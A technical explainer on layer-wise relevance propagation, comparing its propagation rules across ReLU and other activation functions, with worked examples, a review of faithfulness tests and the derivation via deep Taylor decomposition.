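# Layer-wise relevance propagation beyond ReLU networks

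## How relevance propagation turns a prediction into a heatmap

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It starts from the network's output number, such as its score for the class "boat", and passes that number back layer by layer until every pixel or word of the input has a share of it. Colouring the image or text by these shares produces a heatmap. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and offered it for a wide range of architectures. Most of the later theory and testing concerns networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, as Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) acknowledge in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. Their first advice to users is to apply LRP to the kinds of network on which it has already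 worked. Many networks now in use have other nonlinearities, so it matters which of the method's rules rely on ReLU.

### Neurons and activation functions

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units, the neurons. A neuron takes the outputs of the layer below, multiplies each by a number (its weight), adds up the products and adds a constant (the bias). The result is the neuron's pre-activation, $z$. A fixed nonlinear function $g$, the activation function, then turns the pre-activation into the neuron's output, or activation, $a$. With $j$ for neurons in the lower layer and $k$ for neurons in the upper one:

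$$z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k, \qquad a_k = g(z_k)$$

The product $a_j w_{jk}$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$. Networks are difficult to explain because of $g$. If $g$ were the identity, the network would reduce to one weighted sum of its inputs, and each input's share of the output would be its term in that sum.

The discussion below uses seven activation functions. A function saturates if it approaches a constant as $z$ becomes very positive or very negative.

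| Function | Formula | Zero at zero? | Can be negative? | Saturates? | Piecewise linear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z)$ | yes | no | for negative $z$, at 0 | yes |
| Leaky ReLU | $z$ if $z > 0$, otherwise $cz$ with a small $c$ such as 0.01 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| tanh | $(e^z - e^{-z})/(e^z + e^{-z})$ | yes | yes | on both sides, at −1 and 1 | no |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ | no, 0.5 | no | on both sides, at 0 and 1 | no |
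| Softplus | $\ln(1 + e^z)$ | no, about 0.69 | no | for negative $z$, at 0 | no |
| GELU | $z\,\Phi(z)$ | yes | yes, down to about −0.17 | for negative $z$, at 0 | no |
| SiLU | $z/(1 + e^{-z})$ | yes | yes, down to about −0.28 | for negative $z$, at 0 | no |

In the formula for GELU, $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Because ReLU is piecewise linear, a ReLU network behaves as one fixed linear function of its input as long as none of its neurons switches between on and off. A set of inputs over which this holds is called a linear region.

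### What a heatmap asserts

Bach and colleagues assume a classifier whose score $f(x)$ is positive when the structure it is meant to detect is present and negative when it is absent, with zero marking the greatest uncertainty. A heatmap assigns each input a relevance $R_i$, and these relevances sum, at least approximately, to $f(x)$. Positive relevance means the input counted as evidence for the structure, and negative relevance means it counted as evidence against it.

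A heatmap shows what the network uses, which may be something a person would never look at. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a handwritten 3. An outline of the whole digit would be a poor explanation, because much of that outline also fits an 8. The missing stroke on the left is part of what distinguishes a 3 from an 8, so a good heatmap marks that empty region. The paper also notes that a score of zero loses some of its meaning in networks trained to choose among many classes. Such a network only needs to give the right class the highest score, so its point of greatest uncertainty may well lie above zero.

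The heatmap's colours carry less information than the relevance values behind them. For a colour image, one usually sums the relevances of each pixel's three channels. Bach and colleagues then divide these sums by the largest absolute value in the image, so a class with weak evidence can look as vivid as one with strong evidence. When that difference matters, they suggest scaling over a whole set of images.

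### The backward pass

The procedure is the same whichever rule one uses:

1. Run the network forward on the input and keep every activation.
2. Choose the output neuron to explain and set its relevance to its score. In a classifier this is the score before softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities.
3. Divide the relevance $R_k$ of each neuron $k$ in that layer among the neurons that feed it. Write $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ for the part that goes to neuron $j$.
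4. Add up what each lower neuron receives: $R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 one layer further down until the inputs are reached.

Step 3 must satisfy conservation, which means that the parts a neuron passes down add up to its own relevance, $\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k$. Each layer's relevances, including the input layer's, therefore add up to $f(x)$. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which divides at each junction of a circuit without loss.

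Conservation alone does not make a heatmap sensible. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which each input of a linear classifier receives relevance in proportion to the absolute size of its contribution. This conserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so the heatmap cannot show evidence against the prediction. A sensible heatmap therefore also depends on how step 3 divides the relevance.

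### Five rules in one notation

LRP-0 divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k$$

The bias appears only in the denominator $z_k$, and *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification Tasks* (2021) accordingly describes it as an extra neuron that counts only there. Bach and colleagues calculate that the inputs of neuron $k$ together receive $R_k(1 - b_k/z_k)$, while the bias absorbs the rest, or injects some if it has the opposite sign to $z_k$. They allow this remainder to be spread over the inputs afterwards. Some statements of the rule, such as the one in *EVO-LRP* (2025), leave the bias out of the denominator, which makes conservation exact.

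A second problem arises when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Then $z_k$ is close to zero and the shares can grow without limit. Contributions of 2 and −1.9, for instance, turn a relevance of 1 into shares of 20 and −19. The epsilon-rule adds a small positive number $\varepsilon$ that pushes the denominator away from zero:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

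Here $\mathrm{sign}(0)$ counts as +1. The price is that $\varepsilon$ absorbs some relevance too, and a very large $\varepsilon$ absorbs nearly all of it.

The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation by handling the two kinds of contribution separately. Write $(\cdot)^+$ for the positive part of a number, $\max(0, \cdot)$, and $(\cdot)^-$ for the negative part, $\min(0, \cdot)$:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left( \alpha\, \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_{i} (a_i w_{ik})^+} - \beta\, \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^-}{\sum_{i} (a_i w_{ik})^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \beta \ge 0$$

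The index $i$ runs over all the inputs of neuron $k$. Each fraction adds up to 1 over those inputs, so the total is $\alpha - \beta = 1$ times $R_k$. (If a neuron has no negative contributions at all, the second fraction is 0/0 and an implementation needs some convention for it.)

The sign of $\beta$ differs between papers. Bach and colleagues wrote a plus between the two terms and required $\alpha + \beta = 1$. Most later papers use a minus sign, though *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) still has $\alpha + \beta = 1$. The setting that Samek and colleagues report as $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ is therefore the same as Montavon and colleagues' $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$. Bach and colleagues also mention one half for both parameters as an example, which gives positive relevance to inputs that lowered the neuron's activation. The later condition $\beta \ge 0$ excludes this setting,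 since $\beta$ becomes $-1/2$ under the minus-sign convention.

The z-plus rule keeps only the inputs with positive weights:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{i} a_i w_{ik}^+}\, R_k$$

The gamma-rule sits between LRP-0 and z-plus. It leaves all contributions in place and gives those with positive weights extra weight, by a factor that the user sets:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{i} a_i (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}\, R_k$$

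With $\gamma = 0$ and no bias this is LRP-0, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches z-plus.

For non-negative inputs, z-plus is the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Negative inputs can break this equivalence because z-plus, like the gamma rule, uses the sign of the weight, while the alpha-beta rule as written above uses the sign of the contribution. For example, an input of −2 with a weight of −1 contributes +2 to the neuron, but z-plus assigns it no relevance. This cannot happen when the inputs come from a ReLU layer, because they are never negative. Montavon and colleagues also write the alpha-beta rule with the signs of the weights, assuming an activation function with positive outputs.

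None of the five formulas contains the activation function $g$. It affects their results only through the activations from the forward pass and the relevance passed down from the layer above.

### One neuron by hand

Suppose a ReLU neuron has inputs 2 and 1, weights 1 and −1, no bias, and a relevance of 1. The inputs contribute 2 and −1, so the pre-activation and output are both 1.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
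|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Epsilon-rule, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Alpha-beta rule, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Gamma-rule, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1 |
| z-plus rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |

LRP-0 divides the contributions, 2 and −1, by their sum, 1. The epsilon-rule divides them by 1.25, so the resulting shares add up to 0.8 and $\varepsilon$ absorbs the remaining 0.2. The z-plus rule ignores the negative contribution and assigns all the relevance to the first input. The gamma-rule doubles the positive weight, so the contributions become 4 and −1, which sum to 3.

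The alpha-beta rule agrees with LRP-0 here only because of the numbers chosen. If the first input were 3, LRP-0 would give 1.5 and −0.5, while the alpha-beta rule would still give 2 and −1. This is because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fix its totals of positive and negative relevance, regardless of how strongly the neuron's inputs opposed each other.

According to LRP-0, the second input reduced the output, while according to z-plus it contributed nothing. Both rules conserve relevance exactly, so we can't use conservation to decide which explanation is better.

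### Gradient × input

A simpler explanation needs no propagation rules. Compute the derivative of the output with respect to each input, which any deep-learning library can do, and multiply it by the input:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Montavon and colleagues interpret this as the product of whether the feature is present and whether the network reacts to it. For a ReLU network without biases, these products add up exactly to $f(x)$. Such a network satisfies $f(tx) = t f(x)$ for every $t \ge 0$, so the input can shrink towards zero without leaving its linear region, and the output shrinks in proportion. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that only linear functions have this property, which is too strict.

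For the neuron above, gradient × input gives 2 and −1, the same as LRP-0. This time the agreement is no accident. Write each relevance as the activation times some factor, $R_k = a_k c_k$, and put that into LRP-0:

$$c_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\, \frac{g(z_k)}{z_k}\, c_k$$

The chain rule is the same recursion with $g'(z_k)$ in place of the ratio $g(z_k)/z_k$. For ReLU the two are equal, since both are 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. LRP-0 on a ReLU network therefore equals gradient × input, and so does the epsilon-rule as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Sarpong and Commey state the equality for networks without biases, because they leave the bias out of the denominator. If the denominator includes the bias, as in Bach and colleagues, the equality also holds for networks with biases, but the shares no longer add up to the score.

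For other activation functions, the ratio of activation to pre-activation differs from the derivative. A tanh neuron with a pre-activation of 2 has a ratio of about 0.48 and a derivative of about 0.07, so LRP-0 passes nearly seven times as much through it as gradient × input does.

### Faithfulness tests and their main weakness

Several propagation rules conserve relevance exactly or nearly, so choosing among them requires some other test. The usual test is to delete what the heatmap marks as important and check whether the prediction gets worse. Montavon and colleagues recommend choosing the rule this way if the standard settings work poorly.

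The original form, pixel flipping, inverted single black-or-white pixels. Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs. They ranked the regions of an image by relevance, replaced the most relevant 9 × 9 patch with random values, recorded the class score, and went on to the next patch until they had replaced 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image. Their measure is the average drop in score over the steps:

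$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A higher value means the heatmap ranked the patches that mattered ahead of the others. On 5,040 images from each of three collections, LRP scored higher than heatmaps made from plain derivatives and higher than deconvolution, an older method of projecting activations back to the pixels. The epsilon-rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule, and neither rule was tuned.

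A flipping test uses only the order of the relevances. In the neuron worked by hand, setting the first input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, and setting the second to zero raises it to 2, so the true effects of deletion are 1 and −1. LRP-0 matches the second effect and z-plus matches the first, but the test would score them equally because both rules put the inputs in the same order.

A more serious problem is that an image full of random patches looks nothing like the training data. The score may fall because the patches removed evidence the network needed, or because the network never learned to handle such images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A standard image classifier's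 accuracy fell from 76.68% on clean images to 0.5%, but a new network trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. This suggests that most of the drop occurred because the images were unfamiliar, since they still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

Remove-and-retrain trains new networks after each round of deleting input features. On artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, it correctly identified a ranking that put the useless features first as poor, while the same test without retraining made that ranking look informative. But the retrained networks are not the one the heatmap explained, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that ranking methods by these scores alone can also mislead. Others have kept the original network and replaced the deleted pixels more carefully. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*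 (2020) uses inpainting, which estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings.

Careful filling also has a drawback. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared replacement values and found that those that remove information most effectively also push the image away from the training data fastest. Every replacement value it examined had this trade-off. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heatmap method, can score better than serious methods on existing metrics.

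The tests remain in use because there are few alternatives that don't depend on human judgement of the pictures. The better recent work at least varies what replaces the deleted pixels. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which explains a model for images, deletes pixels from the most relevant down and from the least relevant up, and scores the gap between the two curves. It runs the whole test once with the mean colour as the replacement and once with a blurred copy of the image. It ranks pixels by the absolute size of their relevance, whereas Samek and colleagues kept the sign. When the most relevant pixels are deleted first, a pixel with strongly negative relevance is therefore among the first to go if ranked by absolute size, but among the last if the sign is kept, so scores from the two kinds of test are not comparable for any rule that produces negative relevance.

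## The 2015 digit classifiers: the same rules on tanh and ReLU

Bach and colleagues wrote down the conditions that any acceptable propagation rule must meet, observed that many rules meet them, and picked a few that seemed sensible. They had no theory from which to derive the rules. Their approach hardly depended on the activation function, so they could use the same rules on tanh and ReLU networks.

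### A definition by constraints

The simplest condition is that the relevances in every layer add up to the score. That alone would let relevance move between unconnected neurons. In the example network that Bach and colleagues draw, input 3 feeds neurons 5 and 6 but not neuron 4, yet input 3 could receive all of neuron 4's relevance without changing any layer's total. Their definition therefore constrains the relevance $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ sent along each connection. The total a neuron receives from above and the total it passes down must both equal its own relevance.

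Two procedures can produce different heatmaps and both count as LRP, because LRP is neither an algorithm nor an optimisation problem with one best answer. *The LRP Toolbox for Artificial Neural Networks* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016), which accompanied their software, still describes LRP as "a principle which permits multiple solutions".

The counterexample mentioned earlier, in which relevance follows the absolute size of each contribution, shows how much this leaves open. Take a linear classifier $f(x) = b + \sum_d s_d$, where $s_d$ is the term that depends on input $d$. The misleading split is

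$$R_d = f(x)\, \frac{|s_d|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

With the contributions 2 and −1 from the neuron worked by hand, and no bias, the score is 1 and the relevances are 2/3 and 1/3. The second input looks like evidence for the class although it lowered the score. Bach and colleagues replace this with

$$R_d = \frac{b}{V} + s_d$$

where $V$ is the number of inputs. Now the relevances are 2 and −1. The repair isn't perfect, because an equal share of a large bias can hide negative evidence again. If the bias were 3, the score would be 4 and the relevances 3.5 and 0.5.

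They also consider a condition on order. If a neuron has positive relevance and its contributions have a positive sum, an input with a larger positive contribution should never receive less relevance than an input with a smaller positive one. All their rules for neural networks satisfy this condition, but so do the misleading split and a rule that gives every input the same share. Only the informal requirement that positive relevance should mean evidence in favour excludes the misleading split. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, add two more absurd cases, a heatmap that spreads the score evenly over all pixels and one that puts all of it on the first pixel. When the score is non-negative, both heatmaps conserve relevance and contain no negative values.

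### The reasons for the three rules

LRP-0 gives neuron $j$ relevance from neuron $k$ in proportion to $a_j w_{jk}$, because that is the amount $j$ sent to $k$ during prediction. If this amount has the opposite sign to $k$'s total input, $j$ receives relevance of the opposite sign to $k$'s. Bach and colleagues point out this property but do not make it part of the definition.

They introduced the epsilon-rule to keep the shares bounded. Compared with LRP-0, it multiplies every share by

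$$\frac{|z_k|}{|z_k| + \varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a neuron with contributions of 2 and −1.9 passes down only half of what LRP-0 would pass down, while a neuron with a pre-activation of 10 passes down 99%. The stabiliser therefore acts mostly on neurons whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Bach and colleagues suspect that these neurons produce much of the negative relevance in a heatmap, in which case a larger $\varepsilon$ reduces negative relevance as well as numerical instability. Their heatmaps from a pre-trained Caffe photograph classifier are consistent with this. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance, and $\varepsilon = 100$ gave coarser heatmaps with less negative relevance. They describe the argument as qualitative and say they checked it on a small number of images.

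The alpha-beta rule has no stabiliser to absorb relevance, and it lets the user choose how much negative evidence to show. For each neuron with contributions of both signs, it fixes the ratio of negative to positive relevance at $\beta/\alpha$, or one half when $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. Bach and colleagues consider it reasonable for the positive part to always be larger in ReLU neurons, because these neurons fire only when their pre-activation is positive.

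That justification fails for tanh. Suppose a tanh neuron receives contributions of 1 and −2, so its pre-activation is −1 and its output is −0.76. Suppose also that its relevance is 1 and that a negative weight connects it to the next layer, so its negative output raised the score. The contribution of −2 made the output negative, so it supported the score.

| Rule | Contribution of 1 | Contribution of −2 |
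|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −1 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta rule, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 2 | −1 |

The alpha-beta rule gets both signs wrong. This can't happen with ReLU, because a neuron with a pre-activation of −1 outputs zero and receives no relevance. Bach and colleagues did not encounter this problem because they used the alpha-beta rule only on the Caffe network, which has ReLU neurons.

### Two statements about activation functions

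Bach and colleagues make two separate statements about the activation function $g$, and the second is much broader than the first.

The first concerns whether the proportional split makes sense. The contributions add up to the pre-activation $z$, but the relevance to be divided comes from the output $g(z)$. They argue that the contributions remain a sensible measure for tanh and ReLU because both functions increase monotonically and are zero at zero. Monotonicity ensures that an input which raises the pre-activation never lowers the output. The condition at zero ensures that a neuron with no net input has no output, so there is nothing left over for the inputs to explain. (Sigmoid and softplus meet the first condition but not the second.)

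The second statement is that the split does not depend on $g$ at all, as long as the neuron's own relevance stays fixed. It applies to any neuron of the form

$$a_k = g_k\!\left(\sum_j h_{jk}(a_j)\right)$$

where each $h_{jk}$ is a function of one input only. In an ordinary layer, $h_{jk}(a_j)$ is just $a_j w_{jk}$. Local renormalisation, which divides a neuron's output by a measure of its neighbours' activity, does not fit this form, and there they fall back on a Taylor approximation.

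The neuron worked by hand confirms the second statement. Its contributions are 2 and −1, and its pre-activation is 1. Its output is 1 with ReLU and 0.762 with tanh. If its relevance is 1 in both cases, LRP-0 assigns the inputs 2 and −1 with either activation. If the neuron is the network's output, its relevance equals its score, and the tanh version assigns 1.523 and −0.762, which are in the same ratio.

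This invariance holds for any $g$, including functions for which the result is useless. If $g(z) = z^2$, which is zero at zero but not monotonic, the neuron's output is 1 and the inputs again receive relevances of 2 and −1. But setting the first input to zero changes the pre-activation from 1 to −1 and leaves the output at 1, so the input with a relevance of 2 made no difference to the output. The second statement guarantees only that the rule can be computed, so the first is still needed as a reason to believe the result.

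The condition that the neuron's relevance stays fixed is important because it doesn't hold in a real network. The activation function sets the neuron's output, and the layer above assigns relevance in proportion to that output. Suppose a second hidden neuron receives the same inputs, 2 and 1, with weights of 1 and 1, giving a pre-activation of 3. The network's score is the sum of the two hidden outputs.

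| | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Output and relevance of the first hidden neuron | 1 | 0.762 |
| Output and relevance of the second hidden neuron | 3 | 0.995 |
| Score | 4 | 1.757 |
| Relevance of the first input | 4 | 2.187 |
| Relevance of the second input | 0 | −0.430 |

The second input opposes the first hidden neuron and supports the second. With ReLU, the two effects cancel exactly. With tanh, the second hidden neuron is close to saturation and has only 1.3 times the relevance of the first, compared with three times with ReLU, so the opposing effect is larger. The heatmap therefore changes, even though each hidden neuron still divides its relevance in the same ratio.

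The change is justified in this example because setting the second input to zero leaves the ReLU score at 4 but raises the tanh score from 1.757 to 1.928. In the tanh network, LRP-0 gives this input relevance with the right sign but about two and a half times the size of the actual effect.

### A tanh network trained on centred digits

Bach and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their first network passes an image's 784 pixels through two layers of 400 tanh neurons to ten outputs, one for each digit. After 50,000 training steps, it classified 98.25% of the test images correctly. They computed the heatmaps with LRP-0, starting from the scores before softmax.

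LRP can produce a heatmap for any of the ten digits, including wrong ones. For an image of a 2, the lower part of the digit received strongly positive relevance in the heatmaps for both 2 and 6, which has a similar lower half. In the heatmap for 6, however, the arc at the top of the 2 received so much negative relevance that the total was below zero, which a heatmap without negative values could not show.

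They also compared the heatmaps with the training data. For each pixel position, they calculated how much of the ink there came from images of a given digit. When they explained an image with respect to a wrong digit, positive relevance often fell on strokes where that digit usually has ink. They had deliberately trained this network without shifted copies of the images, so position was informative and a match was to be expected. The comparison makes the heatmaps plausible, but it checks them only against the data, so a heatmap could match the ink densities even if the network relied on something else.

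They also tried a Taylor expansion of the same network around a root point, a reference input whose score is zero. When a 7 was explained relative to a blank image, most of the positive relevance fell on the horizontal bar at the top. A good root point is hard to find. A search close to the image can end at a point that a person can't tell from the original, so the explanation is uninformative. A search along the line towards the nearest image of another class can leave the range of realistic images. LRP avoids both problems because it doesn't use a second point, and this was a main reason for preferring it.

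### Larger networks with ReLU and with tanh

A second set of experiments compared networks with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons each, either all ReLU or all tanh. To make the networks rely on a digit's shape and not its position, Bach and colleagues added copies of the training images shifted by up to 4 pixels, together with 10% salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels). Training for 1,000,000 steps gave 99.2% accuracy, and a run of 10,000 steps gave about 97.0%.

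They also rescaled the pixels so that white was −1 and black was 1, which lets the absence of a stroke count as evidence in the heatmap. Under LRP-0, an input of zero contributes nothing and can't receive relevance, so if white were zero, the empty parts of an image would always be blank in the heatmap.

For an image of a 4, the heatmaps showed the open space at the top as strong evidence for a 4 and as evidence against a 9, which would have a stroke there. For an image of a 3, they showed the middle stroke as evidence for both a 3 and an 8, and the missing strokes on the left as evidence for a 3 and against an 8.

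The ReLU and tanh networks produced similar heatmaps. Bach and colleagues found those of the ReLU network "arguably more global", meaning that relevance spread over larger areas, and attribute this to ReLU neurons not saturating on both sides. Heatmaps of the ReLU network from the short training run were "clearly" more global. Judging by this wording, the length of training changed the heatmaps more than the activation function did.

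Bach and colleagues explain the similarity by saying that LRP makes no use of gradients and is therefore agnostic to the type of neuron. But LRP-0 on a ReLU network equals gradient × input, as shown earlier, so the ReLU half of this comparison consisted of gradient × input heatmaps. The rule differed from gradient × input only on the tanh networks. They did not report a comparison of the two methods on a tanh network, which would have shown whether the difference was an improvement.

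The similarity between the heatmaps is also weaker evidence than it looks. It was judged by eye, on selected digits, without measuring how closely the heatmaps agreed. It also supports the rule only if the two networks rely on the same parts of the image. That is likely for two accurate digit classifiers trained on the same data, but if they had learned different strategies, similar heatmaps would have been a sign that the rule had failed.

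### Pixel flipping on the ReLU network only

The only quantitative test used the ReLU network from the long training run. Bach and colleagues flipped pixels by multiplying them by −1 and recorded how the scores changed. They reported results for threes and fours (about a thousand test images of each) and averages over all ten digits.

Flipping the pixels with the highest relevance first made the score of the correct digit fall quickly. The score also fell quickly when only background pixels were flipped, which turned threes into eights, as the heatmaps had suggested. Flipping pixels with relevance near zero changed the score much more slowly. In another test, the heatmaps were computed for a wrong digit, and flipping the pixels with the most negative relevance made the network read a 3 as an 8 at some stages. Turning a 4 into a 9 worked less well. The image became a noisy blob on a stick,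 and the score for a 9 rose only moderately.

These results are good evidence that LRP-0 works on this network, but the test suits the rule unusually well. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, changing pixel $x_i$ to $-x_i$ changes the score by

$$-2 x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = -2R_i$$

For a single flip that stays inside the region, the relevance therefore predicts the effect exactly. Many flips together will leave the region, so the test could still have failed, but there was strong reason to expect the first flips to work. Tanh has no such identity, so the test would have been more informative on the tanh network, but Bach and colleagues did not run it there.

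### From arbitrary activations to a heuristic choice

Two months later, Samek and colleagues wrote that LRP applies to any type of neuron, even one with a discontinuous activation function. They described relevance as passing through the nonlinearity unchanged in the backward pass. Their large tests on photographs used existing networks and did not vary the activation function.

Tanh and ReLU could not have tested so broad a claim, since both are continuous, monotonic and zero at zero. Bach and colleagues came closest to testing it in experiments without neural networks. Their classifiers compared small patches of an image with a learned vocabulary of typical patches. The first experiment separated images containing polygons from images containing only circles or nothing. Each patch counted only towards its four closest vocabulary entries, with a weight that halved from each entry to the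 next, so a tiny change in the patch could make a weight jump. The heatmaps, computed with a Taylor expansion for the top layer, were still reasonable, with positive values near polygons, weakly negative values near circles and values close to zero elsewhere. The second experiment, on photographs of buses, people, airplanes and cats, used relevance propagation in every layer. Each patch counted towards eight entries, and the weights could jump in the same way. The heatmaps for cats marked fur-like texture, including some wood and plaster. Both experiments suggest that a discontinuous step does not necessarily ruin a heatmap, though Bach and colleagues judged the results by eye.

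The same group was more cautious in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016). They report that the alpha-beta rule works well for ReLU networks, but that no single rule works equally well for all models, because models differ in their nonlinearities and input ranges.

Bach and colleagues listed the method's weak points at the end of the 2015 paper. Because the procedure handles one layer at a time, some relevance might get stuck in the lower layers and spread at random. They also called their rules heuristic and left open whether the proportional split had an analytical justification. In December 2015 Montavon and colleagues, nearly the same group, wrote that the choice among possible rules had been "mainly heuristic and lacked a strong theoretical justification". Their own justification began with a single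 layer of ReLU neurons. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) concluded that there was still no principled way to pick the rules.

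## The one-layer ReLU network from which the rules were derived

In December 2015, Montavon and colleagues supplied the derivation that Bach and colleagues lacked. Their method, deep Taylor decomposition, treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the layer below and approximates that function by a first-order Taylor expansion. The terms of the expansion become the shares that the neuron passes down. Montavon and colleagues worked this out in full for a network with one layer of ReLU neurons whose outputs are summed, then extended the result to deeper networks. The one-layer case is short enough to follow completely, and it shows where the argument depends on ReLU.

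### Expanding a whole network at once

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a function by a linear one that has the same value and the same slopes at a chosen reference point. For a score $f$ and a reference input $\tilde{x}$:

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + r$$

The remainder $r$ is the difference between $f(x)$ and the linear function. If $\tilde{x}$ is a root point, $f(\tilde{x})$ is zero. If $r$ is also zero, the terms of the sum add up to $f(x)$, and each can serve as the relevance of one input. An input's relevance is the difference between its value and its value at the root point, multiplied by the slope of $f$ with respect to that input at the root point.

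Both conditions can fail. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the product $f(x, y) = xy$ as an example. Its slope at the origin is zero in both directions, so an expansion there assigns nothing to either input. With $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, the whole score of 6 is left in the remainder.

For images, Montavon and colleagues want a root point that removes the detected object and changes little else, such as a street scene with the building blurred out. A natural candidate is the root $\tilde{x}$ nearest to the image $x$. If the function is smooth, its gradient at $\tilde{x}$ points in the same direction as $x - \tilde{x}$, so no input receives negative relevance. But finding this root in a deep network requires a slow search that may not succeed. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding one neuron at a time.

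### One expansion per neuron

The model network has inputs $x_i$, hidden neurons $a_j$ and a score that is the sum of the hidden outputs:

$$a_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big), \quad b_j \le 0, \qquad f(x) = \sum_j a_j$$

The backward pass starts by dividing the score among the hidden neurons. As a function of the hidden outputs, the score is a plain sum, and its roots are all the sets of outputs that add up to zero. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the only root that could occur in the network is the one where every hidden output is zero. The slope with respect to each $a_j$ is 1, and therefore

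$$R_j = 1 \cdot (a_j - 0) = a_j$$

With tanh neurons, this step would have no unique answer. Suppose two of them output 0.8 and 0.2. Relative to the root (0, 0), their relevances are 0.8 and 0.2. But tanh neurons can also output (0.5, −0.5), which sums to zero too, and relative to that root the relevances are 0.3 and 0.7.

Next, each hidden neuron divides its relevance among the inputs. Since $R_j = a_j$, the relevance is a ReLU function of the inputs. If the neuron is inactive, its relevance is zero, so the actual input is already a root and the neuron passes no relevance down.

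If the neuron is active, its nearest roots lie where its pre-activation reaches zero:

$$\sum_i \tilde{x}_i w_{ij} + b_j = 0$$

This equation describes a line when there are two inputs and a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent when there are more. ReLU has a kink there, with a slope of 0 on one side and 1 on the other. The derivation takes the slope from the active side, as *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* spells out. An active ReLU neuron is linear all the way from the actual input to the kink, so the remainder is zero and the share of input $i$ is

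$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = w_{ij}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

Each hidden neuron can have its own root point. To select one, start at the actual input and move in a straight line, with direction $v$, until the pre-activation is zero. Solving for the point where this happens gives

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i - \frac{z_j}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, v_i, \qquad R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

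The fractions add up to 1 for every direction that reaches a root, so relevance is always conserved. Choosing a propagation rule means choosing one of these directions.

### A search direction for each rule

The w-squared rule takes the shortest path to a root, which runs along the weights, $v_i = w_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j$$

Montavon and colleagues intend the w²-rule for inputs that can take any real value. The rule divides each hidden neuron's relevance among the inputs using only the weights, so the input values affect the heatmap only through the relevance of the hidden neurons.

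The derivation of the z-plus rule requires non-negative inputs, such as the outputs of another ReLU layer. With this restriction, the nearest root may be an impossible input, so the z-plus rule uses a root on the line segment between the actual input and a point where every input with a positive weight is zero and the others are unchanged. At that point, the remaining contributions and the bias are all zero or negative, so the neuron is off and there must be a root on the segment. The search direction is $v_i = x_i$ for inputs with positive weights and 0 for the rest, which gives the z-plus formula.

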